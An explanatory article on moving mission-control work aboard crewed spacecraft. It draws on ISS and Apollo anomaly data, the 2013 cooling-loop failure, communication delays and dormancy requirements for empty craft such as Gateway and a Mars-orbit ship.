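# Automating crewed spacecraft for small crews and for periods with nobody aboard

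## How crewed spacecraft are run, and the argument for moving the work aboard

The astronauts aboard a crewed spacecraft run it together with a much larger team of specialists on the ground. These specialists, called flight controllers, work in a mission control centre. Each looks after one part of the spacecraft, watches its telemetry (the measurements its sensors send down) and sends commands back up. NASA has worked this way since its first crewed flights in the early 1960s. The International Space Station (ISS), which has had people aboard continuously since late 2000, relies on ground controllers even more than the space shuttle did. From 2011 on, a NASA project developed and tested software to do part of the controllers' work on the spacecraft itself. The software was intended for crews too small, or too far from Earth, to work as station crews do, and for spacecraft with nobody aboard.

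### What mission control does

NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by the station's flight directors, describes how a team on the ground runs the station. A flight director in Houston leads the team. Some controllers manage the six core systems that keep the station working and its crew alive: power, computers, communications, attitude control (which way the station points), thermal control and life support. Others handle robotics, spacewalks and the crew's timetable. Some of the work is close to housekeeping. In NASA's *Mission Control* (2025), a podcast episode, four controllers describe drawing up the astronauts' daily schedules, keeping track of where equipment is, and managing the station's electricity and internet. Control centres near Moscow, near Munich and in Tsukuba run the Russian, European and Japanese parts of the station, and a centre in Huntsville, Alabama,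 runs the research.

A second group in Houston, the Mission Evaluation Room, backs up the controllers. It is staffed by engineers from NASA and its contractors, mainly Boeing. They keep the design specifications and manufacturing records, and when something breaks, they gather the data and devise a fix.

Shuttle astronauts threw most switches themselves, and controllers on the ground sent fewer than 500 commands on a typical day. The station's control centres together send about 50,000 a day, or some 35 a minute. A command to open a valve may go from Houston to a ground station in New Mexico, then to a relay satellite, the station's main computer and two more layers of computers before the valve moves. The result reaches the controller by the same route within seconds.

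Engineers call this ground-centred operation. Jeremy Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on software for missions to the Moon and Mars, credits it with smaller crews, simpler and lighter vehicles, and cheaper missions. A power specialist in Houston needs no air, water or seat on a rocket, and the computers that help with the analysis don't have to be launched. Most of the station's own computers were designed around an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s, which is enough partly because the harder work of interpretation is done on the ground. McTigue, Panontin and colleagues, in *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*, list what the ground provides as live telemetry, deep knowledge of the systems, and computing power. A spacecraft operating without the ground would need some version of each.

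### Four functions and one experiment rack

Frank sorts the controllers' work during a mission into four functions, each of which answers a question.

- Monitoring: what state is the spacecraft in?
- Planning: what is the spacecraft doing, and when?
- Execution: what is the next activity, and how did the last one turn out?
- Fault management: is something wrong, and if so, what has failed and what does the failure affect?

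An anomaly is any behaviour that differs from what the controllers expected, whatever the cause. A fault is a defect or failure in a component, and a single fault may cause dozens of anomalies. Fault management therefore includes tracing anomalies back to the fault and then recovering from it.

Switching on an experiment rack involves all four functions. A rack is a cabinet that supplies experiments with power, cooling and data connections. Stetson, Haddock and colleagues studied one in the station's American laboratory (*AMO EXPRESS*) because it resembled a medical facility that a distant crew might have to start in an emergency. The procedure takes 47 steps, 57 commands and 276 telemetry checks. *AMO-EXPRESS-2.5* (Allen, Elkins and colleagues, 2021) reports that it can occupy three flight controllers, divided between Houston and Huntsville, for 40 minutes or more.

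The planners normally set the time in advance, and the three controllers agree on the conditions. The software that regulates the rack's cooling must be running, and nothing may block the circuit breaker that feeds the rack. The rack's own power switch must also be on, and only an astronaut can move it.

The controllers then carry out the plan. They first set the cooling water flow to 50 kilograms an hour and wait until the flow is in range and the valve has stopped moving. Next they close the circuit breaker. Before enabling the smoke detector, the controller uses two optical readings to calculate how near it is to its alarm threshold, because a detector already past the threshold would set off a fire alarm as soon as it was enabled. The rack's computer then starts up and loads its settings, and the controllers finish with a last round of checks. Throughout the job, they make nearly five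 checks for every command.

Stetson and colleagues turned the controllers' procedure into an onboard script and ran it on the station in November 2014. Their log includes a small example of fault management. The rack's memory unit had already failed and the backup laptop did not power up, so the rack had no settings to load, and the script sent them one by one. At the final checks, the script found the water flow outside the permitted range and halted. The controller in charge of the rack judged the flow acceptable and told the script to continue. The script had detected an anomaly, but a person had to determine that it was not a fault in the rack. Slides on the experiment by Cornelius, Frank and colleagues, *AMO EXPRESS*, list that range check among the things to change.

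### How many people the ground team has

Published staffing counts seem to disagree. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) say in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* that more than 80 system experts are working at any given moment of a mission. In *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025) counts about 70 flight controllers across three daily shifts, in 22 console disciplines.

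Much of the difference probably comes from counting different groups of people. Vera lists more than 50 operators on console, more than 20 specialists on call and more than 30 engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room. Adding the engineers to the operators gives the 80 reported by Parisi and colleagues, while adding the on-call specialists instead gives Vera's 70. The 22 is the number of specialities rather than people.

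If 70 controllers really are spread over three shifts, only about two dozen are at work at once, roughly one for each discipline, and the count of 80 at any moment is too high for an ordinary hour. According to the flight directors' book, the engineers' room is normally staffed only from nine to five on weekdays, and controllers outside the core systems can go home while the crew sleeps, though they stay on call. Eighty is therefore probably the size of the team at full strength. The night shift can telephone the rest of the team, but a distant crew could not. Vera puts the combined console experience of controllers and engineers at about 660 years.

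### What the station already does by itself

Some reactions cannot wait for a person, even one with an instant link, so NASA automated them on the station. Three identical computers sit at the top of the command system. If the one in charge fails, a second takes over almost immediately, and the third can take over if the second fails. The onboard computers detect fires and coolant leaks and respond to the leaks. They switch off equipment when power or cooling runs short (load shedding). In an emergency, they also shut down or reduce some functions to protect the rest of the spacecraft (safing).

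These automatic reactions are quick and narrow. In 2013 the pump in one of the station's two main cooling loops shut itself down because the loop had become too cold. Parisi and colleagues recount that the automatic response more or less ended there. One controller began the restart procedure, others worked out which equipment could safely go without cooling, and engineers searched historical and manufacturing data that existed only on the ground. The investigation and repair took twelve days of round-the-clock work and ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

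### Automation, crew autonomy and vehicle autonomy

The pump's shutdown is an example of automation, in which a machine carries out a set task without a person performing each step. Autonomy is the ability to pursue goals without outside control, and the term is clear only when we specify who is autonomous and from whom. Crew autonomy is the crew's ability to run the spacecraft and its mission without waiting for mission control. Vehicle autonomy is the spacecraft's ability to run itself without the crew or the ground.

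More automation does not always give the crew or the vehicle more autonomy. In the 2014 test, a controller on the ground started the rack script with a single command, so the task was highly automated but the crew had no part in it. In a later test, the astronauts started the script themselves. Allen and colleagues then designed a version, with a simulated rack, in which the astronauts would also choose the time of day and deal with any problems. Each change moved authority from the ground to the crew, while the script did much the same job. None of these versions gave the vehicle autonomy, because the rack stayed off until a person started the script.

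Frank makes a similar distinction. Software for crew autonomy gives astronauts tools for the four functions, while a vehicle system manager is top-level software that coordinates all the subsystems. Frank describes the manager as turning the spacecraft into a robot that can operate when the astronauts are away or have other work.

Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, argue against trying to reproduce mission control aboard the spacecraft, for two reasons. The size of the vehicle and the state of the technology would allow only some of mission control's abilities aboard. The approach would also leave the crew with little to do when something breaks, although they think people adapt to new problems far better than any foreseeable software. The second reason was a judgement about the technology of 2019 and could date more quickly than the first, which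 depends partly on mass and volume.

### How long a signal takes

Published delay figures are sometimes one-way and sometimes round-trip. The difference matters because a controller sees a problem only after a one-way delay, and the call to the crew then takes another one-way delay to arrive.

| Location | One-way delay | Round-trip delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit (ISS) | near zero | near zero |
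| Moon, travel time of the signal alone | 1.3 seconds | about 2.6 seconds |
| Moon, expected on Artemis missions | about 2.5 to 7 seconds | 5 to 14 seconds |
| Mars at its closest | about 3 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | about 22 minutes | about 44 minutes |

The light-travel times come from Wu and Vera and from Stetson and colleagues, doubled for the round trip. The range for Artemis, NASA's current lunar programme, comes from a round-trip estimate by Parisi and colleagues, halved for the one-way column. They put the Apollo round trip at 3 seconds and expect longer delays now because NASA's Deep Space Network, which relays the signals, adds time. They give the Mars round trip as up to 40 minutes, which is the table's figure slightly rounded.

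Parisi and colleagues also estimate how much work ground controllers have to give up as the communication delay grows. At a round-trip delay of around 3 seconds, the crew has to do the piloting, as on the Apollo lunar module. Between 5 and 10 seconds, controllers may no longer be able to stop an astronaut's mistake as it happens. At one to five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone, and at about ten minutes the whole immediate response moves aboard. Only the first threshold is based on flight experience. Parisi and colleagues derived the others by replaying past incidents on paper with a delay added, and they call the thresholds notional.

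### The argument, and the three causes inside it

Frank argues that running spacecraft from the ground worked because crews stayed close to Earth. Coming missions would have crews of about four, long periods with nobody aboard and, in the case of Mars, a need to operate independently of mission control. A small crew cannot take on all the work that ground controllers now do, and at times there would be no crew aboard to do any of it, so the spacecraft has to do more of it automatically. Frank's main example was the lunar station Gateway, on which NASA stopped work in 2026, but the argument does not depend on that station.

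There are three separate reasons to move the work aboard: the crew is small, the spacecraft is sometimes empty, and contact with Earth is slow or absent. Discussions often treat these as one reason, but it helps to consider what each would require by itself.

Spacecraft normally carry few people. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the ISS had crews of two for several expeditions, and ground controllers kept running it. An empty spacecraft is also manageable if its link to the ground is good. Between the launch of the station's first module in 1998 and the arrival of its first resident crew in 2000, the full control team worked one nine-hour shift a day, Monday to Friday, and a duty officer and a flight director covered the remaining hours. Submarines and Antarctic bases operate with slow contact, but Parisi and colleagues observe that such expeditions tend to have large, experienced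 crews and plenty of spares.

Problems arise when these causes combine. A crew of four on the way to Mars has far fewer people than mission control and cannot get its help within the half hour that may matter. An empty spacecraft that loses contact with the ground has only its software to run it. The case for moving the work aboard is strong in both situations. The Mars crew needs diagnoses and advice that four busy people can use and check, while the empty craft needs software that can also act on its diagnoses. Near the Moon the case is weaker than Frank's outline suggests, because controllers can still do most of their work from the ground with a delay of a few seconds. There the case depends on interruptions in contact, fast procedures that the ground can no longer supervise step by step, and the value of the crew's time.

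## Why a small crew cannot replace mission control

A crew needs little help from the ground when little is going wrong. The main argument for moving mission control's work aboard is that sometimes something breaks that no procedure covers, and people have to find the cause before the failure does serious harm. NASA researchers have counted how often this happened on the ISS and on Apollo.

### How often a spacecraft needs urgent diagnosis

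The engineers who support the station record its problems in a database of "items for investigation". *Human-Systems Integration Needs Analysis for On-board Anomaly Resolution During Earth Independent Operations* (Panontin, Parisi and colleagues, 2021) lists 67 high-priority items from that database between 2002 and 2019. About half were malfunctions in vehicle systems such as cooling, power and life support. *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen and colleagues, 2022), a report for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, uses the same total and classifies 33 of the items as vehicle incidents that needed urgent diagnosis. It defines an urgent anomaly as one that affects a critical system, uses up an essential resource, or has an unknown cause and no set procedure, perhaps with little time before it does harm.

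Published totals differ slightly. Panontin and colleagues give 35 vehicle malfunctions rather than 33, perhaps because they included some that were not urgent. Vera, McTigue and colleagues (2022), in *NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study*, give a high-priority total of 68, which Vera repeats in 2025. These differences hardly affect the rate. Thirty-three incidents come to 1.7 a year counting from 2000, when the first crew arrived, and 1.8 counting from 2002.

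Most of the urgent anomalies occurred in the station's first six years, its "burn-in" phase, when there were three or four a year. That leaves about one a year since then. The station also raises about 29 alarms a year in the class that calls for immediate action to prevent injury or damage. Most of these presumably had a familiar cause or a ready response.

Apollo had more trouble than the space station in much less time. Its 11 crewed missions produced 362 anomalies, of which Valinia and colleagues class 35 as urgent and significant. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues report in *NASA’S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that on 10 of the 11 missions, the crew relied heavily on mission control's expertise in real time to deal with such an anomaly. Even if every mission had lasted 12 days, as the longest did, 35 incidents would amount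 to about 97 a year, more than 50 times the station's rate. Poorer hardware is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Apollo crews fitted dockings, landings and launches into a few days, in vehicles that had hardly flown before, and the analysts took their Apollo list from mission reports rather than from an investigation database.

If urgent anomalies occur independently at a steady rate of *r* a year, a mission of *t* years will have an average of *rt* anomalies, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At the station's average rate of 1.7 a year, *rt* for a 30-day mission is 1.7 × 30/365, or 0.14, and the chance is about 13%.

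| Urgent anomalies a year | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Expected number in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (station average) | 13% | about 5 |
| 3 (burn-in, low) | 22% | 9 |
| 4 (burn-in, high) | 28% | 12 |

Valinia and colleagues estimate a more than 50% chance of a serious problem of uncertain origin on the way to Mars. At a rate of 1.7 such problems a year, the chance of at least one passes 50% after about five months.

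The station's rate may not apply to a Mars craft. The ISS is far larger, so it has more parts to fail, and crews were still adding modules during its first decade, which probably caused some of the early trouble. A smaller craft assembled and tested near Earth might have fewer anomalies. But Valinia and colleagues point out that a Mars mission of two or three years would fit entirely inside a burn-in phase like the station's. The station's rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 33 events, which are consistent with a true average anywhere between about 1.2 and 2.4 a year. But even at half the station's average rate, a three-year mission would have a 92% chance of at least one urgent anomaly.

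### The cooling failure of December 2013

The pump shutdown of 2013 shows how much work one such anomaly can cause. Valinia and colleagues reconstructed it from more than 90 documents, and Vera and colleagues add details of what the controllers could and could not see.

The station sheds heat through two external loops of ammonia, A and B. Inside the cabin, water collects heat from the equipment and passes it to the ammonia in heat exchangers. When loop A became too cold, the onboard software stopped its pump, because water freezing in an exchanger could have broken the barrier between the two fluids and let poisonous ammonia reach the crew. Equipment that depended on loop A then began to warm up, including switches and converters in the power system, and loop B could not cool everything.

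Six alarms sounded in the first minute and more than 30 in the first half hour. Controllers told the astronauts to keep to their schedule while mission control dealt with the problem. Controllers had to finish the procedure for restarting the pump within a few hours. Meanwhile, they used records of each system's temperature limits to decide what to move to loop B and what to switch off. They also prepared for whichever further failure would do the most damage.

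The restart procedure set a flow control valve to "full bypass", which should have kept the ammonia from being cooled. Instead, the restart lowered the temperature further. About half an hour into the incident, the controllers realised that the loop was still too cold.

Within 90 minutes of the first alarms, the controllers were testing the valve by commanding it to different positions and watching how the loop responded. It was about 30 degrees out of position and could not reach full bypass. The controllers could not see this directly, because the station had no sensor for the valve's position and its computers calculated the position from the flow. The heat exchanger, where freezing would do the harm, had no temperature sensor either. The valve was in a pump module outside the station, so nobody could look inside it for a blockage.

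The astronauts helped switch off equipment at the end of their working day. The controllers spent the next week trying line heaters and other valves and turning the pump off and on, but these attempts failed. Astronauts then replaced the pump module on a spacewalk. Vera and colleagues report that the whole effort took 14 days, with four shifts a day, while Parisi and colleagues report 12 days.

### The same failure on the way to Mars

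The NASA researchers then worked out how the failure would unfold on a spacecraft bound for Mars with four people aboard and a one-way communication delay of 20 minutes. Parisi and colleagues describe the first two hours.

| Task | ISS, 2013 | Mars projection |
|---|---|---|
| Make sense of about 30 alarms | Controllers | The crew |
| Restart the pump | One controller, with another checking | Two astronauts, one doing the steps and one checking |
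| Decide what to switch off or cool another way | Other controllers | The other two astronauts |
| Test the valve when the restart fails | Controllers and engineers | The crew |
| Search design and manufacturing records | Engineers on the ground | Engineers on the ground, with a delay |

The first two jobs after the alarms occupy all four astronauts. They must also watch equipment temperatures and keep mission control informed, which may leave nobody free to prepare for a second failure.

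In the projected timeline, controllers see the first alarm 20 minutes late and take 15 minutes to work on the problem. Their advice takes another 20 minutes to reach the spacecraft, arriving 55 minutes after the pump stopped. In the real incident, it was clear within half an hour that the restart had not worked. The first advice from Earth would therefore arrive about 25 minutes after the crew learned this, and would address the situation as it was before then. Controllers would not send commands, because they could not know the spacecraft's current state. If the crew asked for guidance on a step of the restart they were unsure about, they would wait at least 40 minutes for an answer.

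The projection is a paper exercise with favourable assumptions: telemetry reaches Earth without a break, the crew completes the restart procedure without help, and the repair eventually succeeds. Valinia and colleagues judged the sequence plausible after interviewing flight controllers, one of whom had worked on the 2013 failure. The interviews support their account of who would have to do what, but the projection cannot be used to estimate how often a crew of four would fail, because it assumes that they succeed.

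### What the crew would be missing

Access to raw data is the smallest part of the problem of replacing mission control. The station generates about 300,000 pieces of data every ten seconds and sends only 30,000 of them to the ground, where controllers request more when they need it. A crew could therefore access more data than Houston does, but station astronauts do not normally see the telemetry that controllers watch, because nobody expects them to monitor it.

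The records needed to interpret the measurements are mostly on Earth. They include drawings, hazard analyses, test results and reports of earlier faults, and Valinia and colleagues found the databases poorly connected even there. The shuttle programme had about 50 separate systems for reporting problems, each with its own vocabulary. During a shuttle flight in 2007, engineers spent nearly 24 hours finding out what lay under one lifted corner of a thermal blanket. Copying such archives onto a spacecraft would not be enough, because four busy people would still have to find the relevant records and understand them.

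A small crew has much less expertise than mission control. Valinia and colleagues estimate that a crew of four would have about 91 years of relevant work experience between them, compared with about 660 for the ground team. Controllers also specialize, taking about two years to certify on one system and then working with it constantly. Astronauts receive about two years of basic training and two more after assignment to a flight, but that training is divided among nearly 20 subjects, from electrical power to medicine and robotics. They may have forgotten some of what they learned by the time they need it.

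A small crew would also have too few hours to do the monitoring that is done on the ground. Valinia and colleagues compare 1,440 person-hours of expert monitoring a day on the ground with the 64 that four astronauts could manage if they did nothing but watch telemetry and sleep. The larger number assumes that 60 controllers are at their consoles around the clock. If the 60 are instead divided among three eight-hour shifts, the total is 480, which fits better with the same report's statement that the work takes "hundreds of person hours per day". That is still more than seven times what the crew could manage.

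### Why NASA rates the risk red

NASA's Human System Risk Board keeps a list of about 30 risks to astronauts. Nearly all concern how spaceflight impairs people, such as through radiation or weightlessness. One is that healthy astronauts might be unable to keep their spacecraft working, officially called the risk of adverse outcomes due to inadequate human-systems integration architecture. "Architecture" here means the arrangement of crew, ground experts, software, data and procedures through which people operate a spacecraft.

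The board ranks risks by likelihood and consequence, and red means high. Buckland and colleagues write that this risk is red for any Mars mission and for lunar missions longer than 30 days. The likelihood is based on anomaly rates on the station and Apollo, and the consequence is the possible loss of the mission or crew.

Malfunctions are just as likely on shorter lunar missions and in Earth orbit, but there the board expects ground support to keep them from becoming disasters, as long as delays and interruptions are small. The ratings therefore differ mainly because of distance and duration. On a long mission far from Earth, advice arrives late, operations are more complex, spare parts are limited and the crew may have no quick way home.

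A red rating is a judgement about priority, and nobody has measured the probability that a crew would fail. Valinia and colleagues found no evidence, inside or outside NASA, showing how a small group that depends on its equipment could survive a long expedition without real-time help from engineers. In *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars*, Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023) plot the chance of an unresolved anomaly over the course of a Mars mission but describe the curve as hypothetical. Vera and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to guide the choice of remedies.

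### The station with two or three people aboard

Crews of two ran the ISS from the spring of 2003 until the summer of 2006. NASA had grounded the shuttles after the loss of Columbia in February 2003, and the remaining cargo ships could not comfortably supply the usual crew of three. Those years were part of the burn-in phase, so at three or four urgent anomalies a year, the crews would have faced about ten. People lived on the station throughout, and mission control was in constant contact with them.

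A second case came in January 2026, when one of the four members of Crew-11, who had flown up in a SpaceX capsule, developed a medical problem. NASA decided the next day to bring all four home. It had never before cut a spaceflight short for a medical reason, according to Spaceflight Now's *Crew 11 safely splashes down after shortened mission* (2026). Their departure on 14 January left two Russian cosmonauts and one NASA astronaut, Chris Williams, on a station that had normally housed seven people since 2020. The station had not been down to three people since 2009, according to Spaceflight Now's *ISS gains new commander as Crew-11 prepares midweek departure* (2026). The four members of Crew-12 arrived on 14 February.

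NPR (2026) reported that the smaller crew would mean fewer experiments and less maintenance. NASA also postponed a spacewalk meant to prepare for new solar arrays. But Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official quoted by Newser, said that the three crew members could operate the normal systems and carry on normal research. NASA (2026) reported that in the last week of January, Williams studied microbes that form films in a spacecraft's water, and the crew packed cargo and maintained laboratory equipment. *Space Station returns to a full crew complement after a month*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that Williams spent most of his time maintaining and monitoring the large, ageing American segment.

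The short-handed crew therefore left undone some work NASA wanted, but the station kept running, as one would expect if controllers do most of the work of running it. A month is a weak test of how emergencies would be handled, however, because at the station's average rate the chance of an urgent anomaly in that time was only about one in eight.

Even a full crew has little time for research. NASA (2026) credits three of the Crew-11 astronauts with a combined total of more than 850 hours of research during their 167-day mission, or about 12 hours a week each. The figure doesn't show how they divided the rest of their time between upkeep and other duties, but it suggests how much automation could help near Earth. If software saved each of the three an hour of upkeep a day, and they spent it on research, their research time would rise by nearly 60%.

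Crew-11 could also return to Earth quickly, which a Mars crew could not do. The patient was back on Earth about a week after falling ill. According to Vera, a crew three or four weeks into a flight to Mars would need about a year to get home. A serious illness would leave a crew of four with three people able to work, and at least one of them would have to care for the patient.

### Larger crews, better training and simpler spacecraft

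Valinia and colleagues estimate that each member of a four-person crew would have to do the monitoring and urgent work of 8 ground staff on an ordinary shift, and of 21 during an anomaly. Matching those teams person for person would take 32 to 84 astronauts. Nuclear submarines, which must operate for long periods without communication, carry 50 to 100 people with the relevant expertise. A Mars crew that large would need far more food, air, water and life-support equipment, which would add mass and maintenance work.

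With a slightly larger crew of six or eight, somebody could have tested the valve while others restarted the pump and switched off equipment. The extra astronauts could also cover for anyone who fell ill. But they would bring few of the ground's 22 specialities, so the crew would gain more labour than expertise.

Training can also help a small crew, but it cannot enable one person to do the simultaneous work of 8 to 21 people or stay awake for all three shifts. Practice during the flight could slow the loss of skills, and Valinia and colleagues recommend teaching crews the reasons behind operating rules so that they can judge when a case falls outside them.

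Simplifying the spacecraft looks more promising, but it would have to remove nearly all urgent anomalies to make onboard diagnosis unnecessary. For a three-year mission to have only a 10% chance of an urgent anomaly, the rate would have to fall to about 0.035 a year, almost 50 times lower than the station's average. Apollo gives little reason to expect that making a spacecraft smaller would be enough to lower the rate that far. Valinia, Folta and colleagues add that more testing and sturdier parts protect against the failures engineers know about, but the hardest cases are those nobody foresaw.

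Better design could make the remaining failures easier to solve. With a position sensor on the valve and a temperature sensor at the heat exchanger, controllers in 2013 could have answered two of their main questions. A pump that astronauts could reach from inside would have let them inspect the valve and perhaps avoid the spacewalk. When the station's oxygen generator failed in 2010, the crew replaced a whole unit because of a fault in one part, the cell stack. That was reasonable with resupply available, but a Mars crew would do better to repair the part and keep the spare unit.

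A faster trip would leave less time for things to break. Valinia, Folta and colleagues found that a round trip of less than 400 days would cut failures by a factor of two or three. But at 1.7 urgent anomalies a year, a 400-day mission would still have an 84% chance of at least one, and the communication delay would be far too long for controllers to manage the response.

Valinia and colleagues (2022) also rejected AI as a complete answer. They argued that diagnostic software could not handle conditions its engineers had not foreseen and needed large amounts of training data. They were judging the methods of early 2022. The calculation of crew hours has not changed since then, but AI has advanced a great deal, so the case against relying on it needs new evidence.

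### Where crew size matters and where distance does

In Earth orbit, the best alternative to moving mission control's work aboard is to leave it on the ground. Communication delay is negligible, and the station's record with crews of two and three suggests that ground control can work with a very small crew. NASA would have to keep paying for it, however. Holbrook, Nemeth and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Organizational Resilience in the International Space Station (ISS) Program*, warned that the programme risked losing experienced staff through retirement and turnover, a finding that dates from 2017. More recently, according to SpaceQ, NASA's safety advisers reported that budget cuts had left the station so little margin that failed parts or late cargo ships could force American astronauts home early. Onboard software might replace some of the lost expertise, but so might hiring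 controllers, and software would not make up for late cargo.

Small crew size alone is therefore a reason to use software that saves the crew time or reacts to fires and leaks faster than a few people can. It gives little reason to move diagnosis away from a ground team that has a good communications link and more people to do the work.

Near the Moon, a short communication delay begins to interfere with the fastest exchanges. During a docking problem on Apollo 14, the crew and mission control exchanged 154 messages in an hour and 44 minutes. If those had been 77 questions and answers, a round-trip delay of 14 seconds would have added about 18 minutes of waiting. That is tolerable in many situations, but it could have been too much on Apollo 13, when controllers believed that a failing fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. The crew had to start the lunar module and save the navigation data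 by a procedure that normally took about 20 minutes, and the controllers shortened it while reading it to them. Mission control could still do most of the diagnosis for problems that develop over hours. Near the Moon, the loss of quick resupply and a quick return would matter more than the delay.

If messages took 40 minutes to make the round trip, as they can near Mars, the Apollo 14 conversation would have had room for only two questions and answers. A submarine-sized crew of specialists might manage with that little help. Four generalists near Mars could not ask for help at any moment, as they can near Earth, so much of the first hour's monitoring and diagnosis would have to happen aboard, with software doing a large share. After that hour, the crew might also need spare parts, which better software cannot supply. The 2013 failure was fixed with a replacement pump module, and a Mars crew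 would have one only if it had brought one along.

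## What a spacecraft must do while nobody is aboard

Most plans for the Moon and Mars would leave crewed spacecraft empty for much of their service lives. A crew of four cannot do all of mission control's work, but it can change a pump, restart a computer or put out a fire. An empty spacecraft has only its own equipment and whatever commands reach it from outside.

### Gateway, and the craft that would stand empty now

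For several years NASA's main example was Gateway, a small station that it planned to keep in orbit around the Moon. Frank describes a crew of four who would be aboard for only a few months a year. When empty, Gateway had to be able to run for up to 21 days without contact with the ground. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) adds that NASA planned to limit contact with the empty station to eight hours a week, about 5% of the time. NASA wanted to practise for Mars by running the station as much like a robotic probe as possible.

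In March 2026 NASA announced that it would pause Gateway "in its current form" and focus on a lunar surface base. A month later it ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, one of the modules where astronauts would have lived. According to *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), by NASA's Office of Inspector General, the HALO contract had by then grown to $1.9 billion, and the company was dealing with corrosion throughout the module's main structure. The inspector general estimated that Gateway would not have started operating before 2032, so even without the cancellation NASA would have waited about six years to test the 21-day requirement.

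NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that the station's power and propulsion module would go to Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a nuclear-powered robotic craft that NASA wants to launch to Mars before the end of 2028. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026), HALO will be repurposed for three demonstration missions to the lunar surface. They are to test power, temperature control, communications and unattended operation in equipment that has to survive the lunar night.

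Several other planned spacecraft would spend time empty. The nearest to launch is Haven-1, a commercial station that the American company Vast intends to put into Earth orbit in 2027. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *This could be the Earth-orbiting habitat that replaces the International Space Station* (2026) reports an agreement to send French astronauts there. If crews come only on separate, short missions, the station will have to operate unattended before the first visit and between later ones. NASA has also proposed that commercial modules first attach to the ISS and later detach to become separate stations. NASA would then be one customer among many, so demand for visits would determine how often these stations were empty.

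NASA plans to move from robotic deliveries to the Moon to "semi-habitable" infrastructure that astronauts visit repeatedly, and then to a permanent presence. It initially aims for a landing every six months. If each crew stayed for a month, the infrastructure would be unoccupied for five months out of six.

A lander launched before its crew must also wait in orbit with nobody aboard, and the length of the wait depends on how soon the crew can follow. Artemis astronauts leave Earth in the Orion capsule and change to a separately launched lander for the descent. Cowing (2026), in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, quotes Isaacman as saying that China will soon be able to land astronauts with two launches.

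Mars missions would leave spacecraft empty for the longest periods. *Design Considerations for Spacecraft Operations During Uncrewed Dormant Phases* (Williams-Byrd, Antol and colleagues, 2016) lists cargo flights of 3.3 years and gaps of three or four years between crews, based on an earlier plan for a Mars campaign. Mars ships would therefore have the greatest need to run themselves, but they are also the least certain to be built, since NASA's 2026 announcement mentions only "eventual journeys to Mars".

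### A ship waiting in Mars orbit

Badger and colleagues worked out in detail what one such ship would have to do. Specialists in twelve areas, from power to robotics, considered the same imaginary mission, in which a crew flies to Mars, leaves its ship in orbit and goes down to the surface. During the stay at Mars, which lasts about 500 days, the ship relays messages and photographs the surface. At the end it must be fit to take the crew home.

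The Sun and Mars both interrupt the ship's contact with Earth. At some point during the stay, the Sun comes between the two planets (superior conjunction), and little or no communication is possible for two to three weeks. Mars also blocks the signal each time the ship passes behind it. A low orbit takes about two hours, and Badger and colleagues assume that the signal is blocked for one hour of each orbit. This is a cautious assumption, because on a circular orbit 400 kilometres up the blockage lasts at most about 42 minutes.

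The astronauts on the surface can partly substitute for mission control. They can see the same telemetry and send the same commands, but only when the ship is overhead or a relay satellite can reach it. They also have their own work to do. Badger and colleagues think it prudent to count on them only in an emergency.

### Why most systems stay on

Engineers call a period with no crew aboard dormancy, though Badger and colleagues, who also use the word, warn that it may mislead. Most of the ship's systems keep running because they depend on one another. The ship must control its attitude to keep its solar arrays facing the Sun and its antennas pointed at Earth. That takes thrusters, whose propellant must not freeze or overheat. Keeping the propellant at the right temperature takes heaters, which need power from the solar arrays. The computers that run all of this also need power and cooling.

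Some equipment can be turned off. The crew stows the laptops and video cameras before leaving, and controllers then shut down the displays and audio. Spare computers can stay off to save power and reduce wear, as long as there is time to start one if the main computer fails.

Unlike the other major systems, life support has less to do when nobody is aboard. The oxygen supply shuts off, which also reduces the danger of fire, and the ship maintains a lower cabin pressure with nitrogen alone. The water recycling equipment stops after the crew has flushed it and treated it with a chemical that kills microbes. The cabin cools, which slows microbial growth, and the air becomes much drier so that water does not condense on cold surfaces.

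Even so, part of life support has to keep working. Fans must move the air, partly to spread heat and partly because a sensor in still air measures only the air right around it. The valves that release excess pressure and the monitors for temperature, pressure and air quality also stay active. Software may also have to run pumps and fans now and then, since some fail to start after sitting idle for a long time.

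### How long the ship can wait for a person

To find out where the ship needs more vehicle autonomy, Badger and colleagues used four measures of how much each subsystem depends on people.

- Mean time between commands is the average time between commands that people expect to send, including responses to known kinds of fault and approvals of automatic actions.
- Mean time between interference is the average time between unplanned human interventions, when something happens that nobody foresaw or the ship behaves differently from the engineers' models.
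- Mean time between telemetry is how long the ground can go without data and still monitor the subsystem adequately.
- Time to criticality is the time from the first sign of a problem until it seriously harms operations if no human responds.

Longer is better for all four. Badger and colleagues' argument requires lengthening the time to criticality, although they sometimes write of "reducing" it. Safing is one way to lengthen it, since a unit that the software has shut down may do no further damage before an engineer can attend to it.

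Three requirements follow from the gaps in contact:

1. The ship must manage without ground control for two to three weeks at a stretch, because the Sun can block communication for that long.
2. Every subsystem must be able to go more than an hour between transmissions of telemetry, because the ship may spend an hour of each orbit behind Mars.
3. Every subsystem must have a time to criticality of several hours or more. During conjunction only the astronauts on the surface can help in an emergency, and the time to criticality has to exceed their longest wait for a link.

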